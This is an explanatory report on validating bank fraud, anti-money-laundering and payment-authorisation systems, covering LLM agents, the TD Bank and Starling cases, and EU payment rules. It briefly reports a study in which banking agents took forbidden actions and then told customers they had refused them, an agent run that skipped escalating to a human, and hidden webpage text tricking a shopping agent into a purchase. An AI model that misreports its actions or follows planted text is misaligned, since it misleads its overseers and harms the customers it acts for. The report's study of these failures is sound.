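Many banks buy their fraud scores from vendors, which may keep their code, training data or methods secret. The Federal Reserve says the same principles apply to these models, and that the bank should learn what it can about the design and data, then check the performance itself. CIMCON, a software company, quotes the PRA's expectation that a vendor model's validation should meet the bank's own internal standards. According to Deloitte, the PRA accepts that vendors will withhold proprietary details but expects banks to get enough information to validate their own use of the model.

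A bank can run its own past payments through the vendor's model and calculate the AUC and calibration without seeing any code. It has to use payments that the vendor did not train on, and these can be hard to identify if the vendor pools data from many banks. Outcomes analysis can show that the model has worked on this bank's clients, but it can't reveal an assumption in the model that will fail later. A bank that can't see the model's code therefore relies more on monitoring.

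### What a pass does not show

Validators can't see every use that follows their approval. Suppose the team that opens accounts starts applying the fraud score to new customers. The validators tested it on payments from established businesses, so their results are little evidence of how it performs on people with no payment history. The Federal Reserve recommends further analysis and a review of existing controls before a bank extends a model to a new use, but the bank can only do this if someone notices the new use first. The bank could configure the scoring service to reject requests from systems outside an approved list, though this would only control access and wouldn't test the model.

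A pass also doesn't show that the threshold is right, since that depends on costs outside the model, or that the system requesting a score is authorised to act on it. The invoice-paying agent could receive a low, correct fraud score for the unauthorised £31,000 payment, because the supplier may well be honest.

Validating models one at a time can also miss a weakness they share. If the bank's credit, fraud and money-laundering models all take customer data from one vendor, a fault in that data could damage all three at once. The Federal Reserve calls for banks to assess this aggregate risk as well as each model.

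### Language-model systems

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) identifies periodic validation's assumption that a validated model's outputs stay stable between reviews. Banks seldom state this assumption. A conventional fraud model mostly satisfies it, because the model returns the same score for the same payment until somebody changes it. A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, so the same invoice can produce different answers.

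Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero does not always remove it. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested five models on financial tasks, with 16 runs per condition. At temperature zero, two small models gave identical outputs every time, while the largest reached only 12.5% consistency. Both researchers work for IBM, which makes one of those two small models, and they counted even a harmless rewording as a difference. The result is therefore poor evidence that large models make less reliable decisions, though it does suggest that a bank can't assume repeatable outputs. One cause, which the paper credits Thinking Machines Lab with identifying, is that servers process requests in batches, and batch size can affect the output.

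Agents can also reach the same decision in different ways. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on 50 synthetic data errors, three times each. The agent repeated its decision on 84% of the cases but its sequence of tools on only 26%. In one case, involving a negative trade price, all three runs quarantined the record, but only one called the tool that escalates to a human. Skipping that escalation probably matters, though a different order of lookups may not.

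Such figures depend heavily on the number of repetitions. If an agent gives its usual answer 90% of the time and one other answer the rest of the time, all its answers will match in about 73% of sets of three runs and 43% of sets of eight.

The wording of a prompt can also change a model's answer. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, asked a small Gemini model to classify the risk of a borrower with an income of €60,000 and debt payments of €24,000. They worded the question five ways and ran each version 100 times. The correct answer under the rules in the prompt was "medium risk", but some wordings produced answers of "high risk". Asking the model to review its answer did not reliably help. With one wording, the model sometimes began with "high risk" and corrected itself further down, so a program that read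 only the first line would have recorded the wrong class.

Their remedy is to validate the whole distribution of answers. The bank runs each task many times, records the share of each answer, and repeats this after a change or at intervals. One measure of the change is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares. If the shares move from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%, the distance is 0.10. The method requires only the model's answers, so a bank can use it to look for unannounced vendor updates. But it can easily miss rare errors. Ahmadi Achachlouei calculates that a bank needs 299 independent tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. At a rate just below that, an agent that pays 10,000 invoices a month could still get almost 100 wrong.

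The bank also has to decide what it is testing, because a model's performance may depend on its harness, the surrounding software that selects its information, gives it tools and checks its actions. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested four language models on 156 simulated retail-banking cases in each of five harnesses, 3,120 episodes in all. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of it reviewed each action, but 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's policy, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. Another model's results barely changed. The test of whether harness effects differ between models fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), so the results are a reason for caution about testing in a single harness, but they do not firmly rank the models.

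No harness fixed the errors in date arithmetic, such as whether a customer was still inside a 14-day withdrawal period. An exploratory analysis found that in 26% of the violations, the agent took an action and then sent the customer a message denying it. A validator who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal, so Huyut wants testers to read the action log. The simulated bank never stopped a forbidden action. Only the reviewing copy of the model could block one before it took effect, and violations fell from 9.6% of episodes without this reviewer to 6.4% with it in the same harness.

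*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) proposes validating the whole system and treating a new model, prompt or tool as a controlled change. Each change would trigger regression tests, which rerun accepted cases, known failures and high-risk scenarios. To locate a fault, testers would replay tasks with one component altered. Before full release, the agent would run in shadow mode, processing real work without its instructions taking effect. Regression tests could catch a change like the deleted sentence in the invoice agent's prompt, provided the test set included an unusually large invoice. The proposal comes from a consultancy and includes no measurements of how many failures the tests would prevent.

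*Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) argues that many existing controls, including model-risk management, still work for generative AI, but several participants in Bank of England roundtables (2026) saw limits in the traditional approach to validation. Both views seem partly right. Validators can still examine an agent's design, data, code and results, but they have to test the agent together with its prompt and tools, and repeat the tests far more often than once a year.

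### AI agents that assist validators

Banks could also use AI agents to do some of this testing. SR 26-2 doesn't cover such agents, even when it covers the model they help to validate. Ahmadi Achachlouei argues that comparing agent-assisted validation with a bank's current manual work overstates the agent's value. Preparing for an agent usually means digitising the evidence and automating standard tests, and those steps find faults even without the agent.

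The proposed experiment therefore uses a stricter baseline, an automated workflow with fixed tests and no language model. The agent gets credit for detection only for faults that this workflow did not report. Ahmadi Achachlouei tried the scoring on six versions of the synthetic scorecard, with five faults in total. The automated workflow reported three, including the wrong weight and the misplaced 80% boundary. It missed the poorly calibrated group and a gap in the evidence on how the model affects different groups of people.

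No AI agent has yet taken the test. The study used five scripted policies whose behaviour was known in advance. The "parrot" policy only repeated the workflow's report and still scored three faults out of five, so all of that apparent gain came from plain automation. Three other flawed policies also scored three out of five. One escalated everything, one reported harmless differences as defects, and one accepted whatever the developers had written. Only the "ideal" policy found all five faults, but its author had written its answers, so any gain from using an agent is still unmeasured.

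Ahmadi Achachlouei then added an automatic calibration check for each group of borrowers to the workflow. The parrot's score rose to four out of five, although the parrot had not changed. The evaluation had also needed repair, since earlier versions had passed all their own checks despite containing nine defects. One defect left missing or invalid answers out of the miss rate.

A planned pilot would give a real agent 24 cases and have two validators score its answers independently. Even a perfect result would not show whether the agent saves money. With fixed costs of $100,000 spread over 20 validations, a further $100 per validation and staff time at $150 an hour, the agent would save money only if it cut more than 34 staff hours from each validation, after subtracting the time people spend checking its work.

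## Transaction monitoring and sanctions screening

Validators can test a model only on the transactions the bank feeds it. In two financial-crime enforcement cases from 2024, most of the failures involved payments and names that the bank's software never examined, so measuring the model's accuracy would not have revealed them. Banks run two kinds of financial-crime check. Anti-money-laundering monitoring mostly leads to a report after the money has moved, while sanctions screening can stop a payment.

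### From transaction to report

Data feeds copy records into the monitoring system from the systems that process payments, cash and cheques. Each record carries a transaction code for its type, such as a cash deposit or an international wire. The monitoring system then applies scenarios, which are rules describing suspicious patterns. Each scenario applies only to certain transaction codes.

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so criminals often split a larger sum into deposits just below that amount. US examiners work from *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual from FFIEC, the council where US bank supervisors agree on common procedures. The BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. The manual gives the example of a filter that reacts only to daily cash above $10,000 and so misses the split deposits. A better filter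 would add up smaller deposits, such as a series of $3,000 payments that reaches $30,000 within 15 days.

Other systems compare a customer's activity with their past activity or with that of similar customers, and some use machine learning to combine many weak signs into one score. The bank then sets a threshold on the score, as it does for fraud.

When a scenario or score crosses its threshold, the system creates an alert. An analyst closes the alert if there is an obvious innocent explanation and otherwise passes it to an investigator, who studies the account's history and the customer's stated business. Investigators also receive referrals from branch staff and inquiries from the police. The bank must file a suspicious activity report if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that transactions totalling $5,000 or more involve criminal money, evade the reporting rules or have no apparent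 lawful purpose.

A bank generally has 30 calendar days to file a suspicious activity report after it first detects the facts behind its suspicion, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that receives these reports, issued the order against TD Bank. If a restaurant makes ten deposits of $3,000 between 1 and 15 March, and an investigator at the bank establishes on 5 April that the restaurant's sales cannot explain the cash, the bank has until 5 May to file. That is 65 days after the first deposit, and the restaurant could have wired the money abroad as early as 16 March.

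A report doesn't freeze the account either. The bank can restrict the customer, monitor the account more closely or end the relationship, and these steps can prevent later transactions, but the bank has to act quickly. Between 2018 and 2021, TD Bank customers received more than $5 billion while the bank was considering closing their accounts or had already decided to close them.

### Why sanctions screening works as a gate

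Sanctions law forbids certain dealings outright, so a bank that pays a sanctioned person has already broken the law by the time an investigator reviews the payment. The UK's FCA therefore expects banks to avoid processing such payments. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) against Starling Bank also describes the expected checks of new and existing customers against the latest sanctions list.

Before releasing the £18,400 payment, the wholesaler's bank compares the names on it with the sanctions list. An exact comparison would miss a listed "Aleksandr Petrov" if the payment named "Alexander Petroff", so screening software usually measures how similar two names are and raises an alert if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The bank then holds the payment while a member of staff compares other details, such as a date of birth or an address. The bank releases the payment only if the match is false.

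Sanctions screening is an authorisation gate, but the bank can't base it on expected loss as it did for fraud, where the expected loss on a £200 payment was too small to justify a phone call. A £200 payment to a sanctioned person is a breach however little the bank stands to lose. The bank can still choose how similar two names must be before it stops a payment, but a loose setting holds up many innocent customers.

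A bank screens customers when they open an account and again as the sanctions list changes. If it rescreens them every 14 days, a customer added to the list the day after a run can use the account for almost two weeks before the next one. Screening each payment may not catch that customer if it checks only the other party.

### Testing coverage and thresholds

Testers first need to know whether every relevant transaction reaches the monitoring system. They can list the bank's products, trace each product's transaction codes to the scenarios meant to cover them, and compare transaction totals between systems. If the payment system processed a million transfers last month and the monitoring system received 940,000, someone has to explain the other 60,000. According to the FFIEC, US examiners also start by asking which customers, products and services an automated system includes. They then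 ask whether the filters are reasonable and whether the method has been independently validated.

Testers next sample on both sides of the alert threshold. They check how many alerts above it were worth raising, and investigate customers just below it as if the system had flagged them. Adjusting the thresholds in response is called tuning.

Suppose a scenario raises an alert when a customer receives $10,000 in a week. Last quarter it produced 1,000 alerts, and 50 led to reports. The bank raises the threshold to $15,000, which leaves 400 alerts and 40 reports. The share of alerts that lead to a report has risen from 5% to 10%, and investigators have less to do. But the bank has also stopped reporting ten suspicious customers, which the new percentage does not reflect.

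Sampling below the original threshold would also help estimate how many suspicious cases it misses. If 2,000 customers received between $8,000 and $10,000, the testers could investigate 200 of them. If four were suspicious, the estimate for the whole group would be about 40, though with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 100. Lowering the threshold to $8,000 would then require 2,000 more investigations for perhaps 40 more reports, and the bank has to decide whether that is worthwhile.

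This method misses any payment that the monitoring system did not receive, because testers draw the sample from that system's own data. A bank can therefore tune its scenarios carefully and still leave most of its transactions unmonitored.

### When a monitoring system counts as a model

A monitoring system that counts as a model must go through the usual validation steps, but banks had long disagreed about which systems count. The law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Regulators Update Guidance on Model Risk Management* reports an industry worry that applying model-risk guidance mechanically could discourage the use of machine learning in this work. In April 2021, the US banking agencies responded with the *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (the Federal Reserve's SR 21-8).

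The agencies left the classification to each bank. They said a model has three components, which take in data and assumptions, turn them into estimates, and present the estimates in a useful form. A tool that flagged every wire transfer above a fixed value, or a system that only added up cash deposits for the mandatory reports, probably wasn't a model. A bank's compliance department could oversee the systems without the model-risk team.

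The agencies still considered it prudent for banks to review their thresholds periodically and have someone independent validate the monitoring system, whatever the bank called that system. Their guidance, which did not have the force of law, also allowed banks to make smaller changes to a model without revalidating all of it, because criminals change their methods. A bank could accept more false alerts in exchange for wider coverage. Validators could use different tests from those they would use on a credit model, because banks have little information about whether their suspicions were correct.

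The agencies withdrew the statement in April 2026, when they replaced SR 11-7. As Orrick notes, nothing specific to money laundering took its place, so the general guidance now covers any monitoring system that meets the new definition of a model. That definition includes a machine learning score, provided the system is not generative or agentic AI, but not a fixed cash limit, because the OCC and the other agencies exclude such simple rules.

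Many systems fall between these two. A scenario may use a plain rule whose threshold analysts chose from a statistical study of past customers, which makes its status as unclear as that of the fraud threshold. Under the 2021 statement, a bank could decide this itself and cite the agencies' permission. It can still use its judgement, but it can no longer cite that statement.

The withdrawal of the old statement probably has a modest practical effect, because neither it nor the new guidance was binding, and the Bank Secrecy Act still requires internal controls and independent testing. It mostly affects banks that relied on the statement's written permission to change models quickly or avoid duplicate testing. A language model that helps to triage alerts would fall outside the new guidance, regardless of how many alerts it closed.

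### Whether machine learning produces better alerts

Independent comparisons of machine learning with rules are scarce, and good ones would be hard to make because banks seldom learn whether a crime took place. A suspicious activity report records only a bank's suspicion. A model trained on past reports learns which customers the old rules flagged and investigators found suspicious. Laundering that the rules missed appears in the data as innocent activity, as unnoticed fraud does.

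A fair test would run the old rules and the machine-learning model on the same transactions. Otherwise, a bank that added new data feeds when it introduced the model could credit the model with finding suspicious activity that the old rules would also have found with those feeds. Investigators would review a sample of each system's alerts without knowing which system raised them, plus some customers that neither flagged.

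TD Bank's change of software shows how large that second effect can be. When the bank compared its old and new monitoring systems in 2023 and 2024, it estimated in one internal presentation that the new one would cover another $220 billion of transactions a month, an increase of 123%. The new system could therefore have raised many more useful alerts without being any better at recognising a suspicious payment.

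US policy now favours AI monitoring tools. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed rules for anti-money-laundering programmes that would give banks credit for effective use of AI and other advanced monitoring, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. The comment period closed in June. Gonzalez, Kleiner and Tsao (2026), in *AI And AML*, call the wider reform the most significant in a generation.

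### TD Bank

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to violating the Bank Secrecy Act and conspiring to launder money. The bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*. The unmonitored share was 74% by value, according to the International Compliance Association's *The high price of negligence*.

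The largest gap was in payments through the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that carries most American wages and bill payments. The monitoring system lacked the transaction codes it needed for 98% of domestic ACH payments. In 2012 staff proposed a monitoring scenario for these payments, but a senior manager rejected it. An internal assessment in 2017 found "no active ACH monitoring" of domestic payments, but later assessments listed ACH as covered, which was true only of international payments, a small part of the total. FinCEN attributes the mistake to the bank never having traced or tested which transactions the system covered.

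TD Bank monitored Zelle, a service for small payments between people, using scenarios designed for wires. One scenario could produce an alert only if an account received at least $10,000 in five business days. Zelle customers could send at most $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days, so a single sender could trigger that alert only by sending the full 30-day limit within those five business days. The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month from the scenarios it cited to a regulator as its Zelle monitoring.

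Other faults were simpler. In June 2023, about 7% of outgoing international wires listed "US" as the destination country, so scenarios for high-risk countries did not apply to them. In 2011, managers paused a scenario for large business cash deposits, supposedly temporarily, and it stayed off for at least a decade. It would have produced more than 150 alerts about one group of customers.

The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* describes the exclusions of ACH and most cheques as intentional and says the bank added no new scenarios from 2014 through 2022. FinCEN counts a dozen new ones between 2013 and 2015, so the starting date may be slightly off. Cost was a large part of the reason, because every new feed produces alerts that need investigators. TD Bank estimated it would need almost three times its anti-money-laundering staff to handle the volumes from its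 new system. One internal message called developing new scenarios "regrettable spend" unless it was absolutely required.

Validators had found some of the problems. In 2015 they judged the tuning statistically inadequate, and in 2017 they wanted the bank to pay attention to catching real cases as well as avoiding false alerts. These criticisms were sound, but even a perfect model would have missed every suspicious payment in the unmonitored 92%, because it would never have scored them. FinCEN found that TD Bank failed to report about $1.5 billion of suspicious transactions over the whole period. The bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements and neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.

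### Starling Bank

Starling, a British bank that operates through a phone app, grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. In September 2024 the FCA fined it almost £29 million for poor sanctions controls and for opening more than 54,000 accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to.

From July 2017, Starling's software compared individual customers only with sanctioned people who were UK citizens or residents. That was 39 of the 3,088 people and organisations on the list, or about 1.3%. The bank's compliance and risk staff discovered the misconfiguration in January 2023, when they noticed that the system had produced no sanctions alerts about individual customers for seven months. Starling corrected the settings and rescreened 3.5 million customers, which produced about 48,000 alerts. It found that at least one sanctioned person had opened an account. Starling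 Bank (2024) accepted the FCA's findings in full.

In March 2021 the FCA had told Starling that the bank was checking customers only against sanctioned people with known links to the UK. Starling had accepted, with little explanation, the risk of missing a sanctioned person who had moved to the UK without the authorities noticing. So the gap was partly a risk Starling had chosen to take, although the FCA attributes the failed matches to a configuration fault.

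Even an excellent name-matching method would have failed, because the software never compared customers with the other 3,049 entries. Starling could have exposed the fault with a very simple test, by creating a dummy customer with the name of a sanctioned person living abroad and checking for an alert. But it had no formal method for testing the system, at launch or later. It also had no regular report of alert numbers, which would have shown that there were no alerts for seven months.

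Starling also did not screen some of its international payments, and it screened the rest with a tool meant for screening customers. A later review of almost four million past payments produced 795,712 alerts, roughly one for every five payments, and found some potential breaches. The review included targeted searches, so a live system might raise fewer alerts. Still, a gate that held close to one payment in five would be very hard to run, and a bank would be under pressure to loosen it.

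### Payments that an AI agent starts

Automated monitoring systems collect deposits, withdrawals, transfers and cash-machine transactions from the bank's main records. These records usually show whose account paid whom, how much and when, but seldom which AI system started a payment or what authority it had. If the wholesaler's invoice agent uses the company's ordinary login, its mistaken payment of £18,400 will leave almost the same record as the clerk's genuine payment.

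A bank could give payments from agents their own transaction code, preferably from the start. TD Bank did not do this for Zelle payments until about three years after it launched Zelle. The code would show that a payment came from an agent, but the monitoring system would also need the agent's limits at the time to tell whether the payment was authorised.

Even with that information, investigators would be looking for financial crime rather than breaches of the agent's authority. The £31,000 that the agent paid to an unapproved supplier breached its authority, but if the supplier is honest, there is no crime to report. The tenfold overpayment might produce an alert because it is unusual, and an investigator could correctly close it as an innocent mistake. Screening would release both payments if neither supplier was on the sanctions list. If an agent adds a supplier to the approved list,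 no money moves, so the monitoring system receives nothing until the first payment.

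## Authorising a payment in real time

A bank has little time to decide whether to release a payment. A card purchase normally needs an answer within a second or two, and an instant transfer in euros has to reach the payee within ten seconds. The fraud checks a bank makes in that time are called transaction monitoring in EU payment law, but they are separate from the anti-money-laundering systems of the same name, which review payments afterwards.

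### The order of the checks

The bank first authenticates the payer by checking that the instruction comes from the customer. EU law requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments. The payer must provide at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires these proofs to produce a code that the bank accepts only once. It also requires the bank to block further attempts, at least temporarily, after no more than five consecutive failures.

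For an online payment, the code must also match the amount and the payee, a requirement known as dynamic linking. The bank shows the payer both details, and changing either makes the code invalid. If malware replaced the supplier's account number after the wholesaler's clerk had approved the payment, the bank would reject it. Batch payments are less protected because the code only has to match the total amount and the payees. If somebody swapped the amounts in a batch that paid €18,400 to one supplier and €1,840 to another, a code that met only the minimum standard would still be valid.

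The bank then checks the balance and the sanctions lists, and confirms that the account is open, that nobody has reported the card stolen and that the amount is within the customer's limits. If a payment breaks one of the hard limits, the bank normally stops it outright with a hard block.

The bank then scores the payment for fraud risk. The Commission requires banks to consider at least the amount, lists of stolen credentials, known fraud scenarios and signs of malware. If the bank supplied the device or app, it must also consider how the customer has used it. Visa claims that card issuers' systems score transfers from a card to another account, and block suspicious ones, within milliseconds. Visa has a commercial interest in that claim, but the speed is plausible because a conventional fraud model needs few calculations per payment. Fetching the customer's history often takes longer than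 computing the score.

Finally, the bank applies its decision rule. It can approve the payment, decline it, hold it for staff to review, or ask the customer for more proof of identity, such as a fingerprint in the banking app. Holds are mainly useful for transfers, since a customer at a shop till can't wait for an investigator to review the payment.

The bank also needs a rule for when its fraud system doesn't respond. Approving payments by default means none are checked for fraud during an outage, while declining them by default leaves every customer unable to pay. One compromise is to approve only small payments. Card networks can also approve or decline payments on behalf of an offline issuer, using limits the issuer chose beforehand.

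### Where to set the threshold

Holding the wholesaler's payment in the earlier example cost the bank £25 whether or not the payment was fraudulent. Declining a payment costs the bank money only if the payment is genuine. Let p be the probability of fraud, L the bank's loss if it approves a fraudulent payment, and C the cost of declining a genuine one. C includes the lost fee, the call to the helpdesk and the chance that the customer uses another bank's card next time.

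Approving the payment has an expected cost of p × L. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The bank should therefore stop the payment when p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + L)

If L is £500 and C is £5, the threshold is 5/505, or about 1%. If C is £50, the threshold is 50/550, or about 9%. A bank that puts C at £5 should decline a payment with a 5% probability of fraud, and a bank that puts C at £50 should approve it, even if both use the same model.

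Banks can only guess at C, because they seldom know why a customer left. L depends partly on the law, because it includes only what the bank itself must pay. Since October 2024, the sending and receiving banks have split the cost of refunds equally for many UK scams. With L halved to £250 and C at £5, the sending bank's threshold almost doubles, to about 2%. If the customer bore the whole loss, L would be zero and the bank would have no direct financial reason to stop even an obvious fraud.

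The bank can also ask the customer for more proof, which is a middle option between approving and declining. Suppose each request costs the bank £0.50 in delays and abandoned purchases, and requests stop 80% of frauds. If L is £500 and p is the probability of fraud, approving costs an average of £500 × p, and asking costs £0.50 + £100 × p. Asking is then better than approving once p is above 0.125%. If C is £50, declining is better than asking only when p is above 33%. Under these assumptions, the bank should ask for more proof on most suspicious payments and decline very few. But the result depends on the 80% figure, and a customer whom a fraudster has deceived can usually provide the proof.

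Fraud is also rare, so most of the payments a bank flags are genuine, which is known as the base-rate effect. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, a model that catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the good payments will flag 900 frauds and 9,990 good payments, so only 8.3% of its flags are fraud. Catching every fraud would raise that share only to 9.1%, because the flagged good payments would still far outnumber the frauds. Wrongly flagging 0.1% of good payments instead of 1%, while still catching 90% of the frauds, would raise it to 47%.

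A low share can be acceptable. If L is £500 and C is £5, stopping all 10,890 payments prevents £450,000 of fraud and costs £49,950 in customer annoyance. If C is £50, the annoyance costs £499,500, so stopping none of the payments would be better than stopping them all. Raising the threshold to stop only the payments with the highest scores would be better still.

The bank may not know how many good payments it stops. A declined payment never takes place, so nobody reports it as fraud, and an honest customer may just use another card. The bank can get a fair estimate of how often its declines are wrong by letting through a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise decline, though it will lose some money to fraud.

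### The EU exemption for low-risk payments

Strong customer authentication also puts off some genuine customers, so the Commission allows payment providers to skip it for online payments that they identify as low-risk. This exemption is known as transaction risk analysis. The largest payment a provider may exempt depends on its own measured fraud rate:

| Largest payment the provider may exempt | Highest fraud rate allowed, online card payments | Highest fraud rate allowed, online credit transfers |
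|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The EBA has confirmed that a provider needs a fraud rate of 0.06% or less to exempt card payments of up to €250, for example. It has also confirmed that only the provider applying the exemption has to meet the limit, since a card issuer can't be expected to know the fraud rate of the shop's provider.

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent online payments divided by the value of all online payments of the same type, over a rolling 90 days. Fraud counts even if the provider recovers the money. A provider with €200 million of online card payments and €100,000 of fraud has a rate of 0.05%, so it may exempt payments of up to €250. If fraud rises to €130,000, the rate becomes 0.065%, and the provider must immediately tell its supervisor how it plans to lower it. After two consecutive quarters above 0.06%,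 it loses the exemption for payments between €100 and €250. It can use the exemption again after one quarter within the limit, once it has notified the supervisor and supplied evidence.

As well as having a good fraud rate, the provider must score each payment in real time. It can't exempt a payment if it finds unusual spending, an unusual device or location, malware, a known fraud scenario or a payee in a high-risk place.

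The rule is based mostly on results, which gives providers a financial reason to keep fraud down whatever model they use. But the fraud rate includes authenticated payments, so good authentication can hide bad scoring. Suppose the provider above authenticated €180 million of its payments, with €50,000 of fraud, and exempted the other €20 million, also with €50,000 of fraud. Its overall rate would still be 0.05%, but the rate for the exempt payments would be 0.25%, well above every limit in the table. Providers have to record fraud separately for each exemption, so an auditor checking those figures would notice the difference.

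At £18,400, the wholesaler's payment is far too large for this exemption, but other exemptions have no maximum amount. A customer must pass strong authentication to add a payee to their list of trusted beneficiaries, and the bank may then skip authentication for payments to anyone on the list. An AI agent that couldn't authenticate as the customer therefore couldn't add a supplier to the list, but it could pay a listed supplier ten times the amount owed without being asked to authenticate. Companies that use dedicated payment systems can also be exempt if the supervisor is satisfied that the systems are secure enough.

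### The new Payment Services Regulation

The EU is replacing the law behind these rules. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a deal in November 2025. Parliament's economic committee approved the new Regulation by 50 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The Regulation was not yet law on 19 November 2026 because Parliament still had to adopt the text (Legal 500, *EU PSD3/PSR*, 2026).

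Most of the new law will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to Huertas, Schwerdtfeger and Schmidt in *The PSR and PSD3 move forward*. If it entered into force in January 2027, most of it would apply from October 2028. The EBA will have a year from entry into force to draft new exemption rules, including the methods and models that providers may use for risk analysis. Until the new law applies, the fraud rates in the table remain in force.

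The Council of the EU's April 2026 compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would require the payer's bank to check a payment for fraud before executing it, and the payee's bank to check it before making the money available. If the payer's bank has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud, it must suspend the payment. If it lets the payment through anyway, the payer bears none of the loss unless the payer acted fraudulently. The payer's bank must also refund the payment if it can't show the payer that both banks made their checks. These rules raise L in the formula, so banks will probably lower their thresholds.

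Under the same text, a bank may not refuse a payment that meets the conditions of the customer's contract unless the law provides a reason, and an unusual payment is not suspicious merely because it is unusual. This is hard to reconcile with the threshold formula. With L at £500 and C at £5, a bank would stop payments that it believes are almost 99% likely to be genuine, and it is doubtful that a 1% probability of fraud is an objectively justified reason for suspicion. Banks may still ask for strong authentication whenever they think the risk calls for it. They will probably do so for mid-range scores and suspend a payment only when they have more specific evidence, such as another bank's warning about the payee's account.

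For an ordinary transfer, the payer's bank has until the end of the next business day to contact the customer and decide. For an instant transfer, it must decide from the information it already has and give notice of a refusal within ten seconds, with no duty to contact the customer first.

The payee's bank can see the history of the receiving account, which the payer's bank cannot. For example, the payee's bank may notice that a student's account, which normally receives a monthly allowance, has received six business payments in one afternoon. Under the April text, the payee's bank may return money it has good reason to think is fraudulent, and it must do so if the reasons are "clear and incontrovertible". Both banks would also have to share information about suspected fraud.

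### Payee-name checks and delays

A payee-name check compares the name the payer typed with the name on the account. In the UK, where it is called Confirmation of Payee, the result is a match, a close match or no match. The payer can usually go ahead after a warning, so the check is a soft block. EU law already requires similar checks for instant and ordinary credit transfers in euros. The new Regulation extends them to transfers in other currencies, but this extension will apply only 27 months after the Regulation enters into force.

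PYMNTS reported that providers would have to refuse a payment if the name and the account number didn't match. The April text is less strict on suspected fraud, because a mismatch alone is not enough for a bank to suspend a payment. That seems sensible, since many small firms trade under one name and bank under another. The check also doesn't stop a fraudster who gives the victim the true name on the account.

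Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have also let UK banks delay a suspicious sterling payment within the UK until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the instruction. By the end of the first business day after receipt, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. If the clerk sends the £18,400 on Tuesday, the bank has until the end of Wednesday to find such grounds, and it can then hold the payment until the end of the following Monday. It may use the delay only to contact the customer or others, such as the police, and decide what to do. It normally has to tell the customer about the delay, and it pays any resulting interest or charges.

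Fraudsters often press their victims to act at once, so a few days and a conversation with the bank may be enough for a victim to realise what is happening. But the bank can't use these rules to hold a payment for four days over an honest mistake, such as the wholesaler's invoice agent misplacing a decimal point.

### Payments by a customer's own AI agent

Authentication is supposed to show that the customer is giving the instruction. If a customer gives their password and phone codes to an AI agent, the bank can't easily tell the agent from the customer. Technology companies and card networks have therefore designed ways for a customer to give an agent limited permission to pay.

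Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses mandates, which are digital records of what a customer has permitted, signed with the customer's secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, which becomes invalid if even one character of the mandate changes. Customers sign the exact basket and price if they are present, or sign conditions in advance if they will be away, such as printer toner from either of two shops for no more than £200 by Friday.

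Visa and Mastercard replace the card number with another number, called a token. The network can restrict a token to one agent and attach conditions such as a spending limit. A thief who copies the token can do little with it elsewhere. The issuer can recognise that an agent is paying and decline a £240 order if the customer allowed £200.

Live use seems to have been small so far. In December 2025 Visa announced that it and its partners had completed hundreds of payments started by agents, on a network that handles more than 200 billion payments a year. In March 2026 Santander and Mastercard announced a live payment by an AI agent in Europe, made as a controlled test. These are the companies' own accounts. Banks therefore have few past agent payments on which to train or test a fraud model. Some of the usual evidence is also missing, because an agent has no typing rhythm and may buy things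 at night.

A mandate also can't show that the agent bought the right thing. If the agent orders £180 of toner for the wrong printer, or hidden text on a shop's website tricks it into choosing the £195 cartridge, the order still meets every condition the customer signed.

Mandates signed in advance are also hard to reconcile with dynamic linking, because the customer doesn't yet know the exact amount and may not know the shop. The April text allows a payee to request recurring transfers of varying amounts if the payer authenticated the agreement once at the start. That suits an electricity bill, but it is less clear that it could cover an agent that compares shops and picks one.

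### Who reviews the gate

Validators test the fraud model, while operations and technology staff test the fixed limits. The fraud team usually chooses the threshold, and the business usually supplies the values of C and L. A validator who checks only the model's accuracy has no reason to question those values, even though raising C from £5 to £50 changes more decisions than many improvements to the model would.

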